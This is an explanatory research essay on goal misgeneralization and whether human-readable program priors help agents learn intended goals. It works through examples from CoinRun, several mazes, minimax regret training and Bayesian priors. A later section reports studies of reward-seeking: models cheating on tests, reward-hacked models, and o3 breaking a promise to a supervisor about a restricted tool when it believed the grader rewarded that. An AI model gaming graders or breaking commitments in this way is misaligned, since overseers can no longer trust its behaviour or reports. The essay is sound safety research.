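# Do human-readable program priors make learned goals generalize the way humans intend?

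## What is a program prior, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A program prior is a learning system's built-in preference for explanations that can be written as short computer programs. When two explanations fit the data equally well, the system favours the one with the shorter program. Cognitive scientists use program priors to model how people learn a concept from a few examples. In AI safety, program priors are meant to help with agents that seem to perform perfectly in training but have learned a goal their designers never intended. If the learner favoured goals that people find natural to write down, it might learn the intended goal more often, and people might notice when it had not.

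### Many goals fit the same training

Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning. The agent observes a situation and acts, and a reward function written by the designer scores the result with a number. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. During training, an algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more reward. In deployment, the agent acts in whatever situations arise, including some that are new.

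Training covers finitely many situations, and more than one goal will usually fit all of them. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give an example with no neural network in it. Alice teaches a software assistant to book flights by showing it her past choices. The assistant scores each flight by a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, and searches for weights that put Alice's choice on top every time. Alice's own weights are −1, −5 and −3: she dislikes all three, stops most of all. The search happens to return 1, −5 and 2. Here is one of the two lists of flights in the training data:

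| Flight | Cost | Stops | At night | Score, Alice's weights | Score, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (Alice's choice) | 7 | 0 | yes | −10 | 9 |
| B | 4 | 1 | yes | −12 | 1 |
| C | 8 | 1 | no | −13 | 3 |

Flight A comes first in both columns, and the two sets of weights also agree on the other list. But when the assistant chooses between two non-stop flights, a cheap one at noon and an expensive one at midnight, it books the midnight flight. That flight is worse for Alice, even though the assistant's arithmetic is correct.

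Alice's weights are the *intended goal*, which is what the designer (here, the user) wants the agent to pursue both in training and in new situations. The learned weights are a *proxy goal*, which requires the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent competently pursues a proxy goal in a new situation. A *capability failure* occurs when an agent acts incompetently there, whatever its goal, such as when an assistant freezes on an unfamiliar booking page. If Alice's history had included a choice between two non-stop flights at different prices, that choice would have been a *disambiguating example*, a training case where the intended and proxy goals require different behaviour.

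The same agent can fail in both ways. Shah and colleagues took an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that partner around the obstacles and collected penalty after penalty, although it could observe the penalties. It scored far below an agent moving at random. The reward function was correct throughout, so this problem differs from *specification gaming*, in which the designer rewards the wrong thing (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022, *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*).

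Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) formalize the distinction in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They compare two probabilities for the path τ that an agent follows in a new environment. The first, p_agt(τ), is the probability of that path for an agent pursuing some reward function, averaged over a prior on reward functions. The second, p_dev(τ), is its probability under policies with no particular goal, averaged over a prior on policies. The policy has misgeneralized its goal if reward is low and p_agt(τ) is on average larger than p_dev(τ), so even diagnosing the problem requires a prior over goals. Shah and colleagues add that the system must be capable of the intended task in the new setting; otherwise, the case is a capability failure.

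Langosco and colleagues name two prerequisites for this failure: training varied enough to teach real skill, and a proxy that correlates with the intended goal during training but not afterward. Almost every realistic task meets both. Adding disambiguating examples works where the designer can think of the right ones, but nobody can list in advance everything that happens to stay constant during training. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant that learned to book restaurant tables before a pandemic and keeps booking them during it. They therefore suggest also changing what the learner defaults to when the training data fit more than one goal.

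### Inductive bias, priors and programs

A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it prefer one hypothesis over another that fits the data equally well. Gordon and desJardins trace this definition to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 used "bias" to mean any basis for choosing a generalization other than its consistency with the examples.

Every learner needs a bias to classify cases it has not seen. Suppose flights differ in three yes-or-no features, so there are eight kinds of flight and 256 possible rules for accepting or rejecting them. After Alice reveals her verdict on five kinds, eight rules still fit. On any kind she has not mentioned, four of those rules accept and four reject, so a learner with no preference among them can only guess. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, state the general result: without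 bias, a learner classifies unseen cases no better than by random guessing.

In a neural network, the bias comes from the architecture, the training algorithm and to some extent chance, and designers seldom choose it to shape the goals the network learns. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape, then offered them pairs of objects. For most pairs, training had not specified which object to prefer. A single score per object still predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs, and shape generally influenced choices more than colour. Language models have the same problem. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes training a model on multiple-choice questions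 whose right answer was always option A, after which the model pursued that position instead of the right answer.

A *prior* is an inductive bias expressed as probabilities assigned to hypotheses before seeing any data. A *program prior* assigns those probabilities to programs, and usually gives higher probability to programs with a small *description length*, the number of symbols or bits needed to write the hypothesis in a given language. This length depends heavily on the language. Drawing a square takes eight commands if the only ones available are "move" and "left", or fewer with a loop, but it takes one if the language has the command "square". *Library learning* shortens later programs by adding reused pieces of program to the language as named operations. The choice of vocabulary therefore largely determines which programs count as simple. In a *human-fitted program prior*, the vocabulary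 and the weights come from what people say, write or judge plausible.

The languages are mostly small. A *domain-specific language*, or DSL, has basic operations that suit one kind of task. Karel, for instance, is a robot on a grid, with five actions and a few sensors. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, give a policy for it that, with the punctuation tidied, runs to three lines:

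```
if markersPresent:
    pickMarker
    move
```

If a marker lies on the robot's square, the robot picks it up and steps forward; otherwise it does nothing. A reader who has never programmed can follow this program because it has few operations, each one has a name, and the names mean what the reader thinks they mean.

Without descriptive names, a program loses most of its readability. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) includes a program that controls the accelerator of a simulated racing car, and describes it as human-readable. This program too has a single "if". Each branch adds three terms with the coefficients 3.97, 0.01 and 48.79, and the branches differ only in the target engine speed, which is 0.44 when the car is almost exactly on the centre line and 0.40 otherwise. A control engineer will recognise a standard feedback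 controller, but it is hard for anyone to tell from the text what the car will do on a sharp bend.

*Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) limits its job-scheduling programs to a depth of four levels because people struggle with large programs, though it acknowledges that deeper ones make stronger policies.

Names can also mislead. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) recounts an experiment by Avidan and Feitelson, who showed programmers six real functions with either the original variable names, presumably chosen in good faith, or the letters a, b, c. They concluded that misleading names can be worse than meaningless letters. Alpern, Lazer and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments*, confirmed that two developers asked to name the same thing rarely choose the same name, so a name that seems natural to one person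 may not seem natural to another.

### Four ways to use readable programs

The most direct method is to allow only programs. Verma and colleagues restrict the agent to *programmatic policies*, which are written in a DSL or an ordinary programming language rather than as network weights. Their algorithm first trains a neural network, then searches the permitted programs for one that imitates the network closely and earns high reward. This amounts to a prior that gives every policy outside the language probability zero. Such a strong bias can exclude the correct answer. Utgoff and Mitchell describe a learner that must work out when a trick for integrating powers of cosine applies. The trick applies when the power is odd, but the learner cannot learn this from any number of examples because its language has terms for integers and real numbers but none for odd integers.

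A less restrictive method keeps a wide class of programs and weights them by how natural people find them. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) does this with English sentences. A language model proposes rules as sentences, the system translates each one into Python to check it against the data, and the researchers fit the prior over sentences to people's judgments. A program's prior probability is then the sum, over all sentences, of each sentence's probability times the probability that it translates into that program. A rule that people would readily put into words therefore gets a higher prior probability, even if its code is clumsy. The idea is old; Utgoff and Mitchell mention a system from around 1980 whose user stated rules for preferring one description to another.

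Programs can also be used to train a network that never runs them. In *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) trained agents to uncover hidden patterns on a 4×4 grid. Each agent also learned to predict another system's internal summary of the pattern. That system writes drawing programs with commands such as "move", "left" and "pen-down", and predicting its summaries is meant to bias the network towards the abstractions in the programs. The agent's policy is still a set of network weights that people can't read, so this method doesn't help anyone inspect the agent's goal.

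Finally, people can score written hypotheses themselves. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* explains a scheme for this due to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Suppose every husky in some labelled photographs stands on snow. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a husky is a picture with many white pixels in its lower half" fit the labels equally well, and a network may well learn the second. A person would find the first far more plausible. The scheme searches for the text z that maximises the log probability people give to z before seeing any data plus the log probability they give to the observed labels if z is true. People, or a model trained to imitate them, then use that text to label new pictures. The hypotheses are in English and need not be programs, but the prior serves the same purpose.

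### Three claims that need different evidence

Advocates of readable programs may have any of three claims in mind, and support for one can easily pass for support for another.

One claim is that readable programs generalize better than neural policies. To test this, researchers need to compare the two in unseen situations while keeping the rest of the set-up the same. Verma and colleagues found that their programs completed race tracks on which neural drivers crashed. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that this was because the programs drove more slowly, so they retrained neural drivers with a reward that put less weight on speed. Of the drivers that learned to finish their training track, between 69% and 100% also finished the new ones, depending on the track.

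A different claim is that readable programs generalize *towards the intended goal*. Lap times can't test this, because completing a new track satisfies both the intended goal and most plausible proxies for it. A test has to put the agent in situations where the intended goal and a proxy require different behaviour, check that it still acts competently, and record which goal it pursues. Better generalization in the ordinary sense can even hurt. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with one learned model of how the world changes and another of what earns reward. If the reward model is wrong, a more accurate model of the world lets the agent pursue the wrong goal more effectively. Favouring short programs doesn't obviously favour the intended goal either. In the video game CoinRun, agents learned to run to the end of the level instead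 of to the coin, and "go right" is if anything the shorter program. To show that human readability itself helps, an experiment would also need a comparison prior that favours equally short programs in a vocabulary people find alien.

The remaining claim is that people can spot and repair a wrong goal when they can read it. Testing this requires human readers, and the evidence often doesn't include them. *DiPRL* (2026), which presents a method for learning programmatic policies, leaves human evaluation to future work. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, reviewed 25 papers that called formal specifications interpretable and found that none had tested them on anyone but the authors. They then asked 62 people whether a specification, written in a logic that states what must be true and when, guaranteed that a team would win at capture the flag. Participants chose among three answers and were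 right 45% of the time. They tended to approve specifications, so they were worst at catching those that allowed the team to lose. An indented English version did not significantly help them.

Biddulph and Carroll (2026) report more encouraging results in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*. They left a language model's weights unchanged and had an optimizer rewrite its written instructions to earn more reward, on tasks whose reward function had a known loophole. Instructions that led the model to exploit the loophole often described the exploit in plain English, and deleting those passages reduced the exploitation. But another language model did the deleting, and it knew which exploit to remove. The flaw was also in the reward, so this was specification gaming. A proxy goal could be harder to spot in the text, since "go right" is good advice as long as the coin is on the right.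 The most direct test of repair would be to plant a proxy goal in a readable policy, have people who do not know it is there edit the text, and run the edited policy where the proxy and intended goals call for different actions.

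## What goals do neural agents learn when training leaves the goal open?

For years, the idea that an agent could learn the wrong goal from a correct reward function circulated mainly in blog posts. Writers often compared training to evolution, which selected for having descendants and produced people who care about food and love. Langosco and colleagues first demonstrated this experimentally in deep reinforcement learning. They used Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games with software-generated levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a few of them. Their agents saw only the pixels on the screen and normally trained on 100,000 levels. In each experiment, the researchers kept some feature of the game relevant to the goal constant throughout training, then changed it.

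### CoinRun, two mazes and too many keys

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only source of points. During training, it was always at the far right, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to random reachable places, the agents avoided obstacles as skilfully as before, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

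An agent running right will sometimes hit a coin by accident. To find out how often, the researchers also tested with an invisible coin. Their agents missed the visible coin a little less often than the invisible one, so the visible coin attracted them slightly. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, and their agents earned almost the same reward whether or not they could see the coin.

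When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents became far more likely to pursue it in the tests. Shah and colleagues let the coin appear anywhere in the last fifth of every training level, and their agents then collected coins throughout the level. Both fixes change only the training levels, so a designer who suspects that the coin's position matters has little use for a program prior. The prior would have to help in cases where the designer has not suspected a problem.

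In a similar maze experiment, the problem was harder to fix. The agent, a mouse, learned to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner. When Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained more agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, and enlarged the region step by step. Performance improved as the region grew, but the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the corner often had no cheese by then.

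In another maze task, the target during training was a yellow diagonal line in a random position, so the agent couldn't find it by learning a fixed location. In the test, the maze contained a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem in 89% of the 102 trials where the route to the gem didn't pass through the line. This counts as goal misgeneralization if the designer wanted the agent to collect lines, but not if the designer wanted it to collect yellow things.

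In the last game, agents used keys to open chests. Opening a chest used up a key and earned a reward, but picking up a key earned nothing. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce. Test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although they needed only half of them. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

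Langosco and colleagues also examined the two components that their training algorithm uses in the CoinRun agent. The *actor* chooses actions, and the *critic* estimates how much reward lies ahead and helps to train the actor. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The estimate was highest just before the end wall. When the researchers made that wall permeable, the agent ran straight through and kept going right in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall, so predicting the agent's behaviour from the critic's goal would have given the wrong result.

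### Wrong goals outside arcade games

Shah and colleagues asked whether the problem extended beyond games that researchers had designed to produce it. They studied an agent from another team's project that followed a partner between coloured spheres and that nobody had designed to fail. In training, the partner always took the correct route and sometimes vanished partway through, so the agent learned to copy and remember the route. Following the partner earned no reward in itself.

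They also built some of their own cases. In one, an agent on a grid earns a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. Shields earn nothing but destroy monsters on contact. The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters are almost always present and shields are useful. In test episodes of 200 steps, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so they collected fewer apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps did not have this problem, because they had already encountered situations without monsters. The short episodes did contain evidence about the intended goal, since apples earned points and shields never did. But an agent that overvalued shields still scored well, so training did little to correct this.

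Sometimes the agent creates the new situation. In a gridworld where an agent earns reward by chopping trees, the trees regrow more slowly when few are left. While the agent was still unskilled, getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Once it became good at chopping, it cleared nearly the whole forest and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some trees standing. With the minimum regrowth rate set to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct and never recovered.

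Language models can show the same pattern without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Every example had two unknowns and showed the model requesting their values from the user before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but for 6 + 2, which has none, it responded "What's 6?" It had learned to ask at least one question before answering, although its instructions were to give the expression's value once all the variables were known.

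OpenAI fine-tuned InstructGPT to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but when asked how to steal from a grocery store, the model gave detailed advice. It may have learned to be informative from harmless questions and applied this to a harmful one. But the people rating its answers were instructed to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred such advice, in which case the fault was in the feedback and not in how the model generalized. To tell which explanation is right, we would need to know what training rewarded, and we can't learn that by observing the finished model.

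Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to fail, so the examples provide little evidence about how often the problem arises in practice.

### Yellow, or just red and green?

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a stranger explanation for the yellow gem maze result than an apparent preference for colour over shape. They first noticed a flaw in the original set-up. The software shrinks each image before the agent sees it, which made the line invisible about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. They redrew both objects, used a small 5×5 maze without dead ends, and trained over 1,000 agents. Many differed only in their random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training, including the network's initial weights and the levels it sees.

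Most agents trained to find a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line. But many chose the line when it was green instead of red. A real preference for colour over shape would not depend on whether the line was red or green.

The explanation lies in how a computer stores colour. An image reaches the agent as three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light, and yellow is simply red and green together. Against a black background, the objects appear in these channels as follows:

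| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | visible | visible | invisible |
| Yellow gem | visible | visible | invisible |
| Red line | visible | invisible | invisible |
| Green line | invisible | visible | invisible |

An agent can find the yellow line using either the red channel or the green one, and nothing in training favours one over the other. Either channel will let it see the yellow gem, but an agent that uses green won't see the red line, and one that uses red won't see the green line. As this account predicts, the agents that most strongly preferred the green line to the red one also tended to prefer the gem to the red line. The first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second, which leaves much unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, so it may have learned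 something about shape.

The researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line, varying only the random seed. Just one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

"Go to the yellow thing" is a natural description of what the maze agents do, and it fits all their behaviour in training, but it would mislead anyone trying to predict which object they choose next. The networks had learned features that people have no everyday words for. A prior over human concepts could in principle rule such features out, but a readable description that someone attaches to a network afterwards may be wrong about what the network does in situations outside training.

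### What makes one proxy win?

Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy is easier to learn, either because the network picks up its features more readily or because the proxy brings reward more often along the way. The experiments partly support several versions of this idea, but no version covers every case.

One explanation, that agents learn a simple pattern of action, fits CoinRun well but doesn't fit the mouse that headed for the top right corner. In CoinRun, an agent that keeps moving right doesn't need to recognise a coin, and this pattern also explains why the agent ran through the permeable wall. The mouse faced a new maze each time, so no fixed sequence of moves would have reliably got it to the corner.

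Another explanation is that agents learn whatever the network can detect most easily, though what a person sees easily is a poor guide to what that is. The CoinRun critic responded to the end wall at least as strongly as to the coin, and the colour experiments show that the learned goal depends heavily on what remains in the image the network receives. No one kind of feature consistently has the most influence. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did.

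How reliably a feature predicts reward seems to explain only part of which goal an agent learns. When moving a few coins made "go right" less reliable than "get the coin", the agents switched to getting the coin. But in the original CoinRun levels the two were equally reliable, so reliability can't explain why the agents learned to go right. In the corner maze, the agents kept relying on location even after it had become the less reliable guide. An agent doesn't have to learn the best predictor if a worse one already earns nearly all the reward.

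Chance also plays a part, since the same training procedure produced agents with different preferences in the colour experiments. So a designer can't safely infer an agent's goal from the training set-up alone, or even from another agent trained the same way.

### Training where the agent does worst

If a proxy survives because training seldom punishes it, training could seek out the levels where it fails. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied this approach. The *regret* of a policy π in a level θ is the difference between the best expected reward possible there and the reward the policy can expect:

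G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here V is expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less, and the maximum is over all policies π′.

Ordinary training optimizes average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose the total reward in any level lies between 0 and 1, and the intended goal and the proxy call for different behaviour in a fraction α of the training levels. A policy that always pursues the proxy is still optimal in the other levels, so it loses at most α on average. Training never reaches the exact optimum but stops within some tolerance ε of it, so it can end with the proxy policy if α ≤ ε. If the two goals call for different behaviour in a fraction β of deployment levels, and the proxy policy loses more than C in each of those, its average loss in deployment is more than βC. With α = 0.01, β = 1 and C = 0.5, the policy loses at most 0.01 on average in training but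 more than 0.5 in deployment.

*Minimax expected regret* replaces the fixed mix of levels with an adversary, an algorithm that picks the levels where the current policy has the highest regret. The policy is trained to minimize that highest regret. The minimum is zero, because a policy that can see which level it is in can play every level optimally. Any policy within ε of this minimum has an expected regret of at most ε on every mix of levels the adversary can choose, which includes the deployment mix if the adversary can choose all of its levels. A proxy policy that does badly in even a few of the available levels isn't within ε of the minimum, because the adversary would pick only those levels.

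The theorem also doesn't show which policy a network tends to learn. Minimax regret removes policies that would fail somewhere, leaving a program prior to select among the rest.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three gridworlds. In the first, cheese was usually in the corner of a maze. In the second, it was usually on a dish. The third was a version of keys and chests. They varied the share of disambiguating levels from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinary training produced the wrong goal until that share reached about 10% in the corner and chest worlds, and about 1% in the dish world. The share needed therefore depends on the environment, and the 2% that was enough in CoinRun can't be assumed to be enough elsewhere.

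The regret-based methods needed fewer disambiguating levels. In the corner world, all of them produced agents that went for the cheese when 1% of levels were disambiguating. The best method stored high-regret levels and edited them to make similar ones. To estimate regret, it solved each maze to find the best possible reward and subtracted the average reward the current policy had earned in it. This method worked in all three worlds even when only one level in 100,000 was disambiguating.

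Outside a gridworld, designers can rarely calculate the best possible reward for a level, so a more practical method is to estimate it from the agent's highest score on that level. In the chest world, agents seldom did well by luck in levels with many keys and few chests, so this method underestimated how much better they could have done. The adversary then failed to select the levels that would have taught the agent most, and the editing method did worse than ordinary training.

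When training contained no disambiguating levels, the editing method could succeed only if its edits created some. The method also assumes that the designer can run the agent in those levels and that the reward function is correct there. For example, the assistant that kept booking restaurants through a pandemic would have needed training in a simulated pandemic, with a reward for staying at home.

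### Can varied training favour the pursuit of reward itself?

Unlike the CoinRun agent, a large language model can have a concept of a reward function and can reason about the *grader*, the automated process that scores its answers. The model might therefore learn another proxy, which is to do what it believes the grader rewards. It would then do what its designers want only when the two coincide.

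*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*. It differs from reward hacking, which is earning high reward through behaviour the designers did not intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives the example of a model that could cheat on a programming task by writing the expected test results into its code. If the model refrains because it thinks a grader would probably catch it, it is reward-seeking but behaves as intended.

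Good behaviour can't show whether a model is seeking reward, so Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents, including news articles and academic papers. One copy learned that graders reward a certain feature, such as a particular style of code, and that another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The contrast matters because a model that learned only that graders like a style might conclude that users like it too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, defines the *grader gap* as how often the model shows the feature when it believes the grader wants it, minus how often it does so when it believes the other authority wants it. A model that ignores both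 has a gap near zero.

The team applied the method to OpenAI's o3 model at several points in a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it could not finish its task without that tool. The model broke its promise at these rates:

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
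|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Late in training, the model could be very honest, but how honest it was depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted. Averaged over 14 tests of coding style, the model also sided with the grader more as training went on, while its preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little. The strength of this trend varied from test to test.

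To check the measure, the team applied it to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards. This version's average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A working measure should find a larger gap in a model trained this way, but the gap changed far less in a second reward-hacking model, based on Kimi K2.5.

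It is unclear how general the o3 result is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. So this kind of training doesn't always make a model more reward-seeking, and the outcome may depend on the amount of training or the nature of the tasks.

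Moving the coin in CoinRun helped because "go right" then earned less reward than "get the coin". Højmark and colleagues argue that wider training may not remove reward-seeking in this way, because a model that correctly predicts its grader gets high reward in the new situations too. Minimax regret has the same limitation, because it measures regret in reward and a perfect reward-seeker has none.

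Varied training might even encourage reward-seeking. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that a trait can spread during reinforcement learning without being a target of the reward. They derive the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes the average level of a trait. In its simplest form:

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / average w

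z is the amount of the trait in each answer, and w is the factor by which training makes that answer more or less likely. Suppose one answer in ten includes reasoning about the grader, and these answers tend to score better. If an update multiplies their weight by 1.5 and leaves the others unchanged, their share rises from 10% to about 14%, even though nobody rewarded the reasoning itself. In the language models that Soubki and colleagues trained, the equation's estimates closely tracked the changes they observed.

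*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It aims to identify the pressures that spread misaligned traits so that developers can address the root cause.

More diverse training may make reward-seeking more likely, a hypothesis that *Physics of RL* explores with a toy mathematical model. Suppose a developer spreads the same amount of training over a hundred environments instead of one. A trick that works in only one of them then gets about a hundredth of the practice, while a habit that helps in all of them gets as much as before. In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out very improbable and still dominate after training if the training is diverse enough. When the initial probability of reward-seeking and the diversity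 of training are plotted on logarithmic scales, a roughly straight line separates the cases where reward-seeking dominates from those where it doesn't. If real training works like this, a prior against reward-seeking would raise the amount of variety needed to produce it but would not rule it out.

The o3 experiment doesn't test this hypothesis directly, because it compared earlier and later points in a single run. It shows what happened with more training, not with more varied training. Variety also may not favour reward-seeking in particular, since doing what the user wants works across environments too and could benefit just as much. The two strategies diverge when the grader rewards something other than what the user wants, and in those situations the model that satisfies the grader gets the reward by definition. Varied training is therefore safest when the grader rewards what the user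 wants in every added situation. This was easy to arrange in CoinRun, because touching the coin earned the reward wherever the coin was.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* places reward-seeking in a larger family of simple motivations that all score as well as possible in training. According to the paper, reward-seeking isn't especially likely within that family, and it's far from certain that any of these motivations will arise. But because they are simple, a preference for short programs may favour them over the intended goal. "Do what the grader rewards" is five words long whatever the task, and an accurate description of what the designer wants is usually longer.

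## How does a program prior choose between goals that fit the data equally well?

"Do what the grader rewards" is short in English, but a learner needs a rule for turning shortness into probability, and another for combining that probability with evidence. Bayes' rule does the combining. For a program h and data d:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

P(h) is the prior. The *likelihood*, P(d | h), is the probability of the data if h is the right program. The *posterior*, P(h | d), is the probability the learner should give h after seeing the data. P(d) is the same for every program, so it cancels when the learner compares two of them:

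posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The classic program prior is P(h) = 2^(−L), where L is the program's length in bits. This is the chance of writing that exact program by choosing each bit at random. Each extra bit halves the prior, so a program ten bits longer starts out about a thousand times less probable. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, traces the idea to a general theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964.

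Suppose two goals give the same probability to everything that happens in training. Each training level then multiplies the odds between them by 1, so even after a million levels the posterior odds equal the prior odds.

More data usually make the prior gradually irrelevant, but not when the goals fit every new example equally well. In *Bayesian models as tools for exploring inductive biases*, Griffiths fitted curves to ten noisy points from a quadratic. An eighth-degree polynomial passed close to all of them but changed wildly from one sample of ten to the next. With 100 points, it was about as stable as a quadratic fit. The extra points helped because the candidate curves predicted different values for them. Extra levels with the coin at the right-hand end can't help in this way, because "get the coin" and "go right" lead to the same behavior in all of them.

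### A worked example with one coin

Designers can set a prior without assigning a probability to each program by hand. *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning* (Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2008) uses a *probabilistic grammar* to model how people learn categories. The grammar is a set of rules for building expressions, in which every choice has a probability. An expression's prior is the product of the probabilities of the choices that build it. Longer expressions need more choices, so the prior falls roughly exponentially with the number of symbols.

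Here is an invented grammar for a game like CoinRun. With probability 1/2 it produces move(direction), with four equally likely directions. Otherwise it produces reach(thing), with eight equally likely things. The learner watches a skilled player in levels where the coin always lies at the right-hand end, against the end wall. Assume that only three programs fit what the player does, and that they fit equally well. Dividing each prior by the total for all three gives the posterior:

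| Goal | Prior | Posterior | Prior, refitted | Posterior, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| move(right) | 1/2 × 1/4 = 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.1 × 1/4 = 0.025 | 0.10 |
| reach(coin) | 1/2 × 1/8 = 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.9 × 1/8 = 0.1125 | 0.45 |
| reach(end wall) | 1/2 × 1/8 = 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.9 × 1/8 = 0.1125 | 0.45 |

With the original weights, the learner prefers move(right), because there are fewer directions than things. The refitted columns assume that researchers asked people to describe goals in such games and found that they used "reach" nine times in ten. The coin goal then rises from 0.25 to 0.45. All three programs were short and readable from the start and haven't changed, so the improvement comes entirely from the weights.

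The prior still leaves the coin and the end wall tied. A finer fit could break the tie if people name coins as goals more often than walls. If "coin" had a probability of 0.4 within reach(thing) and "end wall" had 0.05, the coin goal would get 0.84. But these weights describe what people usually want, so they would mislead the learner if this designer wanted the agent to reach the end and had put the coin there as decoration.

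Next, the learner sees one level with the coin on a ledge near the start, and the player climbs up to it and stops. Goodman and colleagues let any example be an outlier with some small probability, so that one odd case doesn't eliminate a good rule. In the same spirit, give this run a probability of 0.95 under the coin goal and 0.05 under the other two. With the original weights, the coin goal's posterior is:

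(0.25 × 0.95) / (0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.05) = 0.2375 / 0.275 ≈ 0.86

With the refitted weights, the probability of the coin goal is 0.4275 / 0.455, or about 0.94. The human-fitted prior still gives the coin goal a higher probability, but the single example changed the odds far more than the refitting did. It multiplied the odds in favour of the coin by 19, equivalent to about 4.2 bits of program length. A learner that initially gave the coin goal a 1% probability would reach 16% after one such level and 78% after two. For the same reason, a system that can question its user benefits from asking about cases where the remaining programs disagree.

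Neural agents learn less efficiently than this. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' corner maze, ordinary training still produced the wrong goal when one level in a hundred was disambiguating. Bayes' rule multiplies the evidence from all the levels, so the number of disambiguating levels is what matters, while in ordinary reinforcement learning their proportion matters much more.

### How one new word reverses the preference

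Suppose a programmer adds an operation called "collect" to the original grammar. It takes no argument and means the same as reach(coin). The grammar now chooses between three operations with probability 1/3 each. Two programs express the coin goal, so its prior is the sum of theirs: 1/3 for "collect" and 1/3 × 1/8 for reach(coin). If the programmer instead adds "finish", meaning reach(end wall), the end wall benefits in the same way. After training in which the coin never moves, the posteriors are:

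| Language | move(right) | Coin goal | End-wall goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| With "collect" | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| With "finish" | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.75 |

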